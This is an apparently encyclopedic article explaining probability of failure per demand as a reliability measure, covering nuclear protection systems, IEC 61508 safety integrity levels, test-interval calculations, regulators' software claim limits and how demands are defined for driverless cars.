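# Probability of failure per demand: a reliability measure from nuclear power to autonomous driving

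## What the probability of failure per demand measures

The probability of failure per demand (pfd) measures the reliability of systems that have to act only on particular occasions, called demands. It is the probability that the system fails when a demand occurs. Engineers developed it for safety equipment that is rarely needed, and the usual example is the protection system of a nuclear reactor. That system monitors sensors around the plant and must shut the reactor down when, for example, a pump stops or a pipe leaks. Months without a demand provide little evidence of whether the system will work when needed, so engineers count demands instead of hours. A pfd of 0.001 (10⁻³) means that in the long run the system fails on one demand in a thousand.

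The software-based primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to meet this level. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the goal modest. The station had other protections, including a hard-wired secondary system. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the primary system met the goal.

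A demand is an occasion on which the system must act correctly. *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a demand on a reactor's safety systems as a plant condition that requires them to act. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes a simple device with one input line that signals an abnormal state. If the line stays high for a set period, the device must issue a shutdown command, and afterwards all its memory returns to zero. Each demand therefore has a known starting state, a trigger and an outcome, which is a success if the device issues the command and a failure if it does not. Issuing the command without a trigger is also an error, but it does not count towards the probability of failure per demand because no demand occurred.

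Demands differ from one another. A large pipe break produces one pattern of sensor readings and a failed pump another, and some patterns are far more common than others. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, combines it with the system's behaviour in one formula:

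pfd = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it succeeds, and the sum runs over every possible demand. The NRC study gives a toy profile in which a single input is 0 in 30% of cases and 1 in the other 70%. A program that fails on every 0 and never on a 1 has a pfd of 0.3 under that profile. The same program has a pfd of 0.01 where zeros make up 1% of the inputs.

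### A frequency, and how sure anyone is of it

The pfd is the long-run proportion of demands on which a system would fail if demands were drawn independently from the operational profile forever. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the corresponding measure for driverless cars in the same way.

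Nobody can run the endless experiment, so an assessor has to infer the pfd from a limited number of demands, and the inference carries an uncertainty of its own. Ladkin explains this with a company that makes coins for tossing. If a coin lands heads on every toss in a test, it may be a biased coin, or it may be a fair coin on a lucky run. The coin's tendency to land heads is one matter, and the customer's confidence about that tendency is another. A reliability claim likewise contains two numbers, as in "the pfd is below 0.001, with 95% confidence". The 0.001 describes the system in its surroundings. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence, and it can rise with further testing while the system stays exactly as it was. (Statisticians disagree about what the 95% means. Frequentists read it as the success rate of the method that produced the bound, Bayesians as a degree of belief.)

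Test results are easiest to relate to the pfd when demands are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that the outcome of one demand neither influences nor predicts the outcome of another, and identically distributed means that every demand has the same probability of failure. A series of such demands, each ending in success or failure, is a Bernoulli process. If the pfd is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a pfd of 0.001 and 1,000 demands, this is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

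A system that fails on average once in a thousand demands will pass a thousand-demand test without a failure more than one time in three. Passing does little to distinguish it from a system ten times more reliable, which would pass about 90% of the time. But passing is strong evidence against a pfd of 0.01, because a system that bad would pass only about once in 23,000 attempts.

All of this depends on the i.i.d. assumption, which needs empirical justification. Littlewood and Strigini think it reasonable for reactor protection, where the previous demand may have come a year earlier. The conditions under which it holds in other applications need a longer discussion.

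### Whether software can have a failure probability

Hardware wears out, so few people object to the idea that a relay has some chance of sticking. Software does not wear out, and a program that fails on a particular input in a particular internal state will fail on it every time until someone corrects the fault. The probability of failure for any given input and state is therefore either 1 or 0, which can make a figure like 0.001 seem meaningless.

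The randomness in a pfd is usually attributed to which demand arrives next. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, distinguish the way a fault produces a failure, which is deterministic, from the sequence of failures that a user sees, which is not. In the formula for the pfd, every F(x) is 0 or 1, so the fraction comes entirely from P(x), the frequencies with which the plant produces each demand. A second source of uncertainty is that nobody knows in advance which demands the program mishandles, so the assessor needs a confidence level as well as a pfd.

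A fault contributes to the pfd in proportion to how often demands reach it. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to the pfd.

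The NRC study describes a panel of specialists in software reliability and nuclear risk analysis that Brookhaven National Laboratory convened to settle whether software failures belong in probabilistic models of nuclear plants. The panel agreed that software failure is basically deterministic, but that probability is still the right tool because people's knowledge of the process is incomplete. It also agreed that software failure rates and probabilities are meaningful quantities.

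In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the practising engineers Daniels and Tudor (2022) call the use of a Bernoulli process for software failures "fundamentally flawed". They accept that each execution either succeeds or fails, but deny that the probability of success is usually the same each time. For example, a program with a 16-bit counter that overflows runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when its record of success is longest. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, and Tudor's company sells a formal methods tool.

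Neither example seriously undermines the concept. Ladkin points out that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. If the counter keeps its value between runs, each outcome depends on earlier runs, so the runs are not a Bernoulli process. Resetting the device after each demand removes the problem. The 1997 guidelines had already covered software with memory by having the tester either reset the program before each run or treat its internal state as part of the input. In their 2022 letter, Littlewood and Strigini describe the leap-year case as a textbook sampling mistake, since a program whose behaviour depends on the date must be tested on a proper sample of dates.

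The leap-year example does raise a harder problem, because a tester may not know what the inputs are. Ladkin concedes this and gives a better example than the critics do. When experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea, a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but the team then found that one small component took its timing from GPS signals. An operational profile based on the manufacturer's understanding would not have included the loss of that signal. The accuracy of a pfd estimate therefore depends on knowing what can affect the outcome, and statistics cannot identify factors that the tester has missed.

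The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor allow that the Bernoulli assumption might hold for a software interlock with no internal state, and a shutdown device that resets fully after every demand comes close to that. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the model does not suit every system. They also agree that feasible testing cannot show in advance the reliability that aviation authorities require, which is a probability on the order of one in a billion for the worst failures. The two sides still disagree about how much ordinary software meets the model's conditions. Ladkin thinks a good deal of it can, if engineers are careful about what they count as a trial, but neither side offers a survey that would settle the question.

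The main standards divide along similar lines. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, includes probabilistic testing of software among its recommended techniques. An annex lists how many failure-free demands an assessor needs to support each safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands of required reliability. The annex is informative, so compliance does not depend on it, and Ladkin agrees with the critics that nobody should simply look up a number there. DO-178C, the aviation standard for airborne software, does not accept such figures. It states that developing software to one of its levels does not produce a failure rate that engineers can use like a hardware failure rate. It also gives no guidance on reliability prediction, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". That remark concerns predictions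 from development data, such as program structure and the rate at which testers find defects, and is narrower than Daniels and Tudor's complaint about testing on randomly drawn demands.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Some systems, such as flight control software, act continuously. The software repeatedly reads its sensors and adjusts the aircraft, and each reading is close to the last, so its operation doesn't divide naturally into separate demands. For these systems engineers use a failure rate, such as the expected number of failures per hour. The simplest model is the Poisson process, the continuous counterpart of the Bernoulli process. In a Poisson process, the rate is constant and past failures don't affect future ones. At a rate of 0.001 per hour, the chance of 1,000 hours without a failure is again about 37%.

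A single system may need both measures. The NRC study treats a protection system's failure to shut the reactor down as a probability per demand, and an unnecessary shutdown as a frequency per year because it can happen at any moment. The pfd does not include how often demands arrive. A protection system with a pfd of 0.001 would fail to shut the reactor down about once in a thousand years if there were one demand a year, and about once a century if there were ten.

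In IEC 61508, PFD has a second meaning, and the average PFD is the share of time during which equipment is unable to respond. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) gives an average PFD of about λτ/2 for a component that fails unnoticed at a rate λ and is inspected at intervals of τ, because a failure occurs on average halfway between inspections. At one hidden failure per million hours and one inspection a year, the average PFD is about 0.0044. Engineers use this average for functions that face at most one demand a year, and an hourly failure frequency for functions that face more.

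The formula suits hardware. Ladkin (2017), in *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, argues that ordinary software failures add nothing to its result, because a program that is ready and then mishandles a demand was not out of service beforehand. From here on, pfd means the probability of failure on a randomly drawn demand.

A driverless car operates continuously, as flight control software does, but its driving can also be divided into journeys or encounters with other road users, so the assessor has to choose what counts as one demand. Zhao and colleagues allow a trip (one journey), a mission (one complete operation) or a scenario (a short traffic situation), provided that the assessor can justify the i.i.d. assumption for that unit.

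## How nuclear and process plants use the number

Engineers at nuclear and chemical plants use the pfd mainly to estimate how often an accident will happen. They multiply it by the demand rate, which is how often an event occurs that the protection system has to deal with:

accident rate = demand rate × pfd

A vessel in a chemical plant may burst if its pressure rises too far, so a protection system measures the pressure and closes the feed valve at a set limit. If the pressure reaches that limit once in ten years and the system has a pfd of 0.001, the vessel will burst about once in 10,000 years.

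Engineers also run the calculation backwards, dividing the accident rate they could tolerate by the demand rate to get the highest pfd the protection system may have. In Britain, an operator that meets this limit must still keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes disproportionate to the improvement, as the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations explains in *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997).

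Most plants have several layers of protection, and the demand rate on each layer is the rate at which problems get past the layer before it. If an alarm prompts the operators to correct nine pressure rises in ten, the protection system has one demand in a hundred years instead of one in ten. The estimated accident rate also falls by a factor of ten, even if the alarm is less effective than the plant owner claims. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, warns its inspectors that a plant owner could make the demand rate on the main protection system look far too low by taking a little credit for each of several low-integrity computer systems. ONR limits the combined credit for all such systems in one accident sequence to a pfd of about 0.1.

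### The bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 defines its four safety integrity levels on two scales, one for low-demand functions (at most one demand a year) and one for functions that act more often or continuously. (A failure is dangerous if it leaves the hazard uncontrolled.)

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
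| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours, or about 10⁴. The boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 is a pfd of 0.01 on one scale and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour on the other. A pfd of 0.01 with one demand a year allows an accident about once a century, and a continuous function with 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour allows one about every 114 years.

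*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that the bottom of the SIL 4 band for low-demand functions is a limit on claims. Under the standard, nobody may claim a pfd better than 10⁻⁵, however good the equipment is. The limit is easy to misread because, taken literally, it would require a function to fail at least once in 100,000 demands.

These bands come from the 2010 second edition of the standard. A third edition is close. Voting on its first part, the general requirements, ended on 13 November 2026, but IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still shows it as in development. The main changes given there clarify how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, human factors and security, add detail on staff competence and assessor independence, and separate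 the SIL that a function requires from the quality of development that a product has achieved. None of them concerns the bands. For the new software part, IEC lists added requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a modification.

### Hidden faults and the test interval

The feed valve in the pressure example stands open for months at a time. If it seizes, nothing looks different until somebody tests it or the pressure rises. Let L be the rate at which such hidden faults appear and T the time between tests. At a time t after a test, the probability that the valve has already seized is 1 − e^(−Lt), which is very nearly Lt as long as Lt is small. The probability climbs in an almost straight line from 0 just after one test to LT just before the next. It then drops back to 0, because the test reveals any fault and a fitter repairs it. On a graph this looks like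 the teeth of a saw, and the average height is half the peak, which is where the formula for the average PFD comes from:

average pfd ≈ L × T / 2

A valve that develops two hidden faults per million hours and is tested once a year has an average pfd of 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0088, which is in the SIL 2 band. The pfd rises between tests, and on the day before a test it is about 0.017, which on its own would be in the SIL 1 band.

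Testing more often lowers the average pfd. With a monthly test it would be 0.00073, which is in the SIL 3 band. But a valve may be out of service during a test, and if the plant keeps running, that time counts too. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* adds a term for it, the test length divided by the interval between tests. If each test takes eight hours, monthly testing adds 8/730, or 0.011, and the total of 0.012 is worse than the 0.0097 for yearly testing. The best interval in this example is about four months, which gives an average pfd of 0.0057.

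The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. ONR tells inspectors to treat a hidden fault as present until the next test that would reveal it, which may not be the next scheduled test. If the yearly test misses 5% of the valve's faults, and only an overhaul every ten years finds those, the missed faults contribute 0.0044 to the average pfd. The total becomes 0.0127, and the valve no longer meets SIL 2. Equipment that checks itself continuously can find most hidden faults almost immediately, but ONR tells inspectors to reject any claim that self-checks catch 100% of them.

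The demand itself causes some failures, however long the equipment has been waiting. For example, a motor may burn out from the surge when it starts. The definition of average PFD in IEC 61508 includes a fixed probability per demand for these failures, and shortening the test interval does not reduce that part.

### Where the multiplication fails

Demand rate × pfd estimates the accident rate well for equipment with hidden faults, as long as demands are rare compared with tests. When demands are frequent, it overestimates the rate. Suppose the valve seizes in January, the next test is in December, and the pressure rises every month. The product includes an accident for each of those months, but the first accident would expose the fault, and the operators would repair the valve before restarting the plant.

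A better formula counts faults instead of demands. Each fault appears at a random moment, with some time s left until the next test. If demands arrive at random at a rate D, the probability that at least one arrives in that time is 1 − e^(−Ds). Averaging this over all values of s from 0 to T, and multiplying by the rate L at which faults appear, gives

accident rate ≈ L × (1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT))

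This assumes that faults are rare enough for the chance of two in the same interval to be negligible. The results below are for the valve with two hidden faults per million hours (0.0175 a year) and a yearly test.

| Demands per year | Demand rate × average pfd (accidents per year) | Counting each fault once (accidents per year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00088 | 0.00085 |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0064 |
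| 12 | 0.105 | 0.016 |
| 52 | 0.46 | 0.017 |

At one demand in ten years, the two methods agree to within about 4%. At 12 demands a year, the simple product is more than six times too high, and at 52 a year it predicts an accident about every two years from a valve that seizes about once in 57 years. The correct rate can never exceed L, because each fault causes at most one accident. When demands are very frequent, nearly every fault causes an accident, and the yearly test hardly matters. IEC 61508 has a second scale because, once demands are frequent, the rate at which faults appear is a better measure of the risk than the fraction of time the equipment is out of action.

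In these cases the simple product overestimates the accident rate. It can also underestimate the rate when the event that creates the demand disables the protection. For example, if a fire beneath the vessel raises the pressure and burns through the valve's control cable, the valve fails on that demand. A pfd calculated from the valve's own fault rate and test schedule leaves out this kind of failure.

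### Measured figures: emergency power in the United States

Nuclear plants have some of the best records of how standby equipment performs. A reactor that loses its connection to the grid still needs power for cooling, and in most American plants emergency diesel generators supply it. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) estimated how often the whole emergency power system would fail at 93 American reactors. Idaho National Laboratory did the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), using industry-wide component data in a model of each plant's system.

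| Number of generators, of which one must work | Probability that the system fails to start | Probability that it fails to start or to run for 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 0.00092 | 0.0030 |
| Three | 0.00039 | 0.0013 |
| Four or more | 0.00026 | 0.00045 |
| All plants | 0.00057 | 0.0018 |

The two columns combine different measures. Starting is a single event, so the laboratory records failures to start per demand, but it records failures while running per hour. The model converts the hourly rate into a probability over 24 hours. Running for a day roughly triples the chance of failure. If, for illustration, a typical plant lost outside power once in thirty years, the 24-hour probability implies that its emergency supply would fail about once in 17,000 years. The models leave out recovery by the operators, who may restart a generator or find another source, so the figures cover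 only the machinery.

Going from two generators to four or more cuts the probability of a failed start by less than a factor of four. The probability would fall much further if the generators failed independently, but the models allow for causes that disable several at once, and the generators also share cooling and electrical equipment. The median probability of a failed start is 0.00004, but the mean is 13 times as high because some plants and some possible values of the component data give much higher probabilities. Ma found that over the past ten years the probability of a failed start showed no significant trend, while the probability of failing within 24 hours fell significantly.

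Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, which uses data from 1998 to 2022, found that over the most recent ten years the individual generators had become less likely to fail to start and had spent less time out of service. Improvements like these make old data misleading. As its *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* explains, the laboratory therefore switched from using all data since 1998 to using only the most recent 15 years for the component averages in the NRC's risk models. Each average comes with a probability distribution that represents its uncertainty.

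### Why software needs a different calculation

A diesel generator's chance of failing depends on wear, when it was last tested and the quality of repairs. None of these affects a program, so its pfd stays the same between tests, and running the same test inputs monthly instead of yearly does not reduce it.

The distinction has been part of IEC 61508 since the draft standard, which dealt separately with random hardware faults, common-cause faults, and systematic faults in hardware and software (Brazendale, 1995, *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*). A systematic fault is built into the design, so it causes a failure every time the same conditions occur.

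The risk equation covers ordinary software failures, but the average PFD leaves them out because the program is in service when it mishandles a demand. A valve fault causes one accident and is then repaired, so the simple product overstates the risk when demands are frequent. For software, the product still works as long as the demands are i.i.d. and nobody changes the program. A program with a pfd of 0.001 and 12 demands a year will fail about 0.012 times a year. If its developers correct a fault after an accident, the result is a new program with a new pfd.

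Spare copies also help less with software than with hardware. Two copies of a program that receive the same inputs will usually fail on the same demand, whereas two relays seldom wear out in the same week unless something affects both. ONR therefore tells inspectors that simple duplication has limited benefit for software and that this benefit is hard to prove.

### What regulators accept for software

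ONR holds that a computer-based system should get credit for a pfd of no better than about 0.3 unless the operator makes a robust case for something better. It chose a figure slightly weaker than 0.1 so that anyone who claims even the lowest SIL has to justify it. ONR also considers 10⁻⁴ the best pfd that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. It cites sources including the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide and a common position of nuclear regulators, and allows that better software engineering might one day change this limit.

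Between these limits the acceptable claim depends on the system's safety class, where class 1 is the most important to safety.

| Safety class | Development methods that ONR initially expects | Claim that ONR initially accepts | Best claim with a stronger case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

The table is stricter than IEC 61508. The SIL 2 band runs from 0.01 down to 0.001, but an operator who has used the SIL 2 methods on a class 2 system can initially claim only 0.01, the highest failure probability in the band. Claiming a lower probability requires more evidence. For a class 3 system, for instance, a claim of 0.01 might need the full range of SIL 1 methods and some of the SIL 2 methods.

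The evidence has two parts, and both must be sound. The operator must show that the developers produced the system to a high standard, and people independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product thoroughly. ONR wants the case to rest mainly on this kind of engineering evidence, with statistical testing in support. If the independent examination finds many faults, the operator must fix them, go back through the development process to show that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat as much of the examination as necessary.

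The limit of 10⁻⁴ reflects what assessors can demonstrate in advance. The Advisory Committee calculated that a 10⁻⁴ claim at 99% confidence needs about 46,000 demands without a failure, at several minutes each, and judged that testing for much lower failure probabilities would be infeasible. Software may well be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate in advance. The committee notes that aircraft software had run without failure for years in hundreds of aircraft, but this became known only after the aircraft entered service, and a regulator has to decide before a plant starts up.

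A plant can need a much lower figure than any one computer system can justify. At Sizewell B, reactor protection as a whole had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. The designers divided this between the computer-based primary system, at 10⁻³, and the hard-wired secondary system, at 10⁻⁴. In October 1991, according to the parliamentary record in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister said that the safety inspectors would not allow the primary system's software to operate until the owner had made an acceptable safety case.

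Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴ is only correct if the two systems fail independently. If the secondary system failed in one of every hundred cases where the primary system failed, the combined pfd would be 10⁻⁵, a hundred times worse than the target. The case for Sizewell B relied on the secondary system being simple hardware that had little in common with the software. Despite much research, ONR regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to multiply their figures. The Advisory Committee called claims of extremely high reliability based on complete independence between software systems "not believable". So where a plant needs a pfd below 10⁻⁴, ONR expects a simple hardware system as the backup. It will consider two different computer systems, but only as a special case with its own detailed justification.

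Software figures are also difficult to use in a probabilistic safety analysis, which adds up the frequencies of all the accident sequences at a plant. Most of the numbers in the analysis are best estimates, as likely to be too high as too low, but regulators' figures for software are cautious upper limits, at 95% to 99% confidence. A 10⁻⁴ claim needs about 46,000 failure-free tests at 99% confidence, while ONR puts the number for a best estimate (50% confidence) at about 7,000. Mixing the two kinds of figure makes software look like a bigger share of the risk than it probably is, and can draw attention away from other weaknesses.

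ONR commissioned a study of this problem from the ATLAS consortium, a group of consultants, which held workshops with industry and ONR's inspectors in 2022. The consortium found no accepted method for producing a best estimate of software reliability. Inspectors of control systems agreed that better estimates would be useful, but they worried that lower figures in the risk model could become a "back door" for weaker safety cases. They also trusted software figures only to the nearest power of ten. If hardware and software were each rated at 0.001, they would rate the whole system at 0.001, whereas a risk model would add the two and get 0.002.

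That addition matters more as models become more detailed. If an analyst splits a control system into ten parts and gives each part the cautious figure for the whole, the calculated failure probability will be ten times higher than anyone believes. The model for Hinkley Point C, the nuclear plant under construction in south-west England, avoids this by dividing a system's failures into logic, signal and platform failures and giving each its own smaller figure. Most models also assume that a software failure disables every identical copy at once. The consultants pointed to real cases in which one channel failed while the others kept working, but they still considered the assumption the most straightforward one for most analyses.

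## What counts as one demand: shutdowns, missions, trips, miles and scenarios

A pfd means little until the assessor has settled what one demand is. Six units are in common use.

| Demand | When it starts and ends | What counts as failure | What the number helps to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor shutdown | From the moment the plant needs shutting down until the system has given the command or run out of time | No command, or a late one | Whether a plant's accident rate is low enough |
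| Space mission | From launch to the planned end of the flight | Loss of the craft or of its task | Whether the craft is ready to fly |
| Telephone call | From dialling until the callers hang up | A call that the exchange misroutes or drops | Whether an exchange is good enough to install |
| Car trip | From setting off to parking | A crash, or a lesser event that the assessor chooses | Whether a service may start or grow |
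| Mile | Any mile of driving | The same as for a trip | Whether the cars are as safe as human drivers |
| Traffic scenario | From the first sign of a situation until it is over | A collision or near miss in that situation | Whether a vehicle handles the situations it will meet |

Whatever the unit, somebody must be able to judge at the end of it whether the system performed correctly. Littlewood and Strigini include this requirement in the definition of a test run in their 1997 guidelines. They also recommend looking for a unit in which the chance of failure is roughly constant. If long runs of a program fail no more often than short ones, runs are a sensible unit. If the chance of failure grows with the length of the run, hours or miles are better.

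### Shutdowns, missions and telephone calls

A demand on a reactor protection system is a short sequence of sensor readings. Pressure rises or coolant flow drops over several seconds, and the software may need all the readings from that time to respond correctly. Littlewood and Strigini treat the whole sequence as a single input. If a program reads two sensors in each of 100 successive cycles, the 200 readings together make one demand.

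Real demands of this kind are scarce. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a plant in which the conditions for a shutdown have arisen ten times since it opened. The records of those ten events are realistic test cases worth running, but they are far too few to support a strong claim about reliability, so the testers have to generate most of the demands themselves. Some reactor systems also control the plant during normal running, and Littlewood and Strigini would give that function a separate failure rate over time.

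A space mission has an obvious start and end, but the software acts many thousands of times in between, and each action depends on the ones before it. The useful measure is therefore the probability of failure per flight. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) gives two examples. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system had a 100% chance of destroying the rocket. A failure rate per second would be misleading for Ariane 5, because the software ran correctly for about half a minute after lift-off before failing, and it would have done the same on every flight.

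What counts as failure depends on the mission. Software failures in control systems often come in bursts, because a program that fails in one cycle is likely to fail in the next. Littlewood and Strigini consider a spacecraft that earns money by taking photographs and loses one picture for every failed cycle. Its operator needs to know the total number of failed cycles. If any failure would destroy the craft, only the first in a burst matters, so the operator needs to know the number of bursts. If the craft has enough inertia to survive a short burst, the operator needs to know both how often bursts happen and how long they last.

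Telephone calls are easy to count as demands because each has a beginning, an end and a clear outcome, but a pfd per call is a poor guide to the risk of losing a whole exchange. Littlewood and Strigini would accept fairly modest reliability for individual calls, but they want high reliability against the loss of the exchange, because that would also cut off emergency calls. An exchange that drops one call in 10,000 at random has the same pfd per call as one that loses the same number of calls by shutting down for an hour a year, but the shutdown is more dangerous. The operator therefore needs a separate figure for whole-exchange failures, such as a rate per year.

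### Rules for defining a test run

Testers can restart the software for each test run and continue until the mission or task ends or the software fails. Alternatively, they can start it once, leave it running for a long time, and count each command, transaction or manoeuvre as a run.

Littlewood and Strigini consider restarting the system for each run less troublesome for predicting reliability than one long execution, provided that restarting is practical. The tester then controls the sample, because each run begins from conditions chosen at random. But a telephone exchange holds so much information about calls in progress, busy lines and bills that setting it all to realistic values before each test would take a great deal of time. Running the exchange under load for a while may be the best way to reach a realistic state.

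The guidelines recommend treating the whole mission as one run when software works for a limited time and its successive actions are strongly correlated. A phase, such as launch or landing, can be the run if the phases are independent. If three independent phases have pfds of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0.002, the mission succeeds with probability 0.999 × 0.9995 × 0.998, so its pfd is about 0.0035. This calculation is invalid if a small navigation error during launch makes a failed landing more likely, but testing whole missions would include that effect.

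Whole missions may take too long to test. A thousand runs of a ten-day mission would occupy one real-time simulator for 27 years. Testers may also not have time to run enough complete missions to cover every type they want to, such as those with different payloads, launch seasons and latitudes. In both cases Littlewood and Strigini suggest looking for smaller phases that testers can sample independently and then combine to predict the result of a whole mission.

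Other software has no planned end. A satellite's control program, for example, may run for years longer than its designers intended. For such software, the guidelines recommend estimating a failure rate and using it to calculate the chance of running without failure for any given period. The rate might be per hour, per program cycle or per manoeuvre.

The length of each run still matters in that case. Suppose one mission in five is of a kind that causes many failures, and nobody knows what distinguishes those missions. Four very long test runs would miss that kind 41% of the time (0.8⁴), while twenty shorter runs would miss it about 1% of the time. Resetting the software between runs makes short runs possible, but software that runs for months in service may build up internal states that short runs never reach.

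Testers of software like the telephone exchange have to take their runs from one long execution. Littlewood and Strigini give two ways to limit the influence of one run on another. Testers can choose runs that are far apart, or show from the design that nothing left over from one run affects the next. If neither is possible, the unit is too small, and testers need to lengthen it until successive outcomes are independent in real use.

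### Why driving has no natural demand

Driving is continuous, like flight control, and the software has no fixed end point to work towards, unlike a launcher's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, divides the driving task into functions that take milliseconds, such as steering within a lane, and functions that take seconds, such as overtaking. It leaves out planning the trip and choosing the destination. The passenger or the operator decides where a trip begins and ends.

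The smallest possible demand would be one software cycle, but a car that fails to see a parked lorry in one frame will probably fail to see it in the next. Assessors therefore use larger units. Bishop and colleagues mention a trip, a mile or a kilometre as possibilities.

A trip is the unit that means most to a passenger, who wants to know the chance of arriving safely. It is also the closest thing in driving to a space mission, especially on what the European Commission calls hub-to-hub services, which follow a predefined route between fixed points. A shuttle that makes the same run forty times a day has forty similar trips to count, although traffic and weather vary.

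Defining a demand takes more care for a robotaxi, because the car also drives empty between passengers and can hit a cyclist on the way to a pick-up. An assessor who counts only passenger trips has to decide which trip, if any, to assign such a crash to. If the assessor leaves it out, the pfd per trip will understate the risk to other road users.

When a mile counts as one demand, the assessor divides the distance driven at arbitrary points. Road statistics also use miles, so an assessor can compare a driverless car's probability of failure per mile (pfm) directly with them. For the American figure in 2013, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, take a fatality probability of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, or about one in 92 million miles. Nearly all of the statistical studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed in 2025 measure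 failures per mile.

The assessor also has to choose which event to count. Bishop and colleagues list fatal accidents, all accidents, and potential accidents, such as driving too close to another car. Potential accidents are usually the best choice for safety, because they include cases where luck prevented a crash. But company logs and public records are most complete for serious accidents, so an assessor who needs data may have to count those instead.

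Companies testing on public roads have also recorded disengagements, when control switches to a human driver. Disengagements are frequent enough that their rate can be estimated quickly. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn against treating a falling rate as proof of growing safety, because this rewards companies for reducing disengagements rather than danger. As the software improves, the human driver may also trust it more and become slower to take over when it goes wrong.

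### Safety monitors and emergency brakes

Many driverless cars carry a second, simpler system that watches for danger and brings the car to a safe stop. Unlike the main driving software, this system has natural demands because, like a reactor protection system, it intervenes only when a hazard requires it. Each such hazard is one demand. For an emergency brake, the demand begins when the car must brake to avoid a collision and ends when the danger has passed or the car has hit something.

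The risk equation for chemical plants therefore also applies to cars. If the main software creates a hazard once every 10,000 miles and the monitor misses one hazard in 1,000, the car will crash about once every ten million miles. Braking hard for a plastic bag may cause a rear-end crash, but like an unnecessary reactor shutdown, it counts toward a separate rate, not the pfd.

The demands on a chemical plant's safety system come from the plant, whereas many of the demands on a car's monitor come from the main driving software. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out that the monitor's chance of success therefore depends on what that software does. Suppose the software creates 100 hazards in a million miles and the monitor misses one, for a pfd of 0.01. The developers then improve the software so that it avoids 90 of the hazards, all of which the monitor would have caught. The monitor still misses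 one hazard, but now out of ten, so its pfd rises to 0.1 even though the monitor hasn't changed and the car is as safe as before.

Counting these demands is also harder than counting shutdowns. A crash shows that the monitor missed a hazard, but when the monitor brakes, someone has to decide whether there would otherwise have been a collision. If engineers count unnecessary braking as a success, the estimated pfd will be too low.

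### Traffic scenarios and their levels

A scenario is a short piece of traffic that develops over time. Zhao and colleagues (2025) define it in terms of scenes. A scene is a snapshot of the road, the surroundings and everyone in them, and a scenario is how one scene develops into the next over a sequence. Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
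| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a town street |
| Abstract | The same description in a form that a computer can read | A formal statement that an object of type "pedestrian" crosses the path of an object of type "car" |
| Logical | A range of values for each variable | Car at 20 to 60 km/h, pedestrian at 2 to 5 km/h, road wet or dry |
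| Concrete | One value for each variable | Car at 48 km/h, pedestrian at 4 km/h, road dry |

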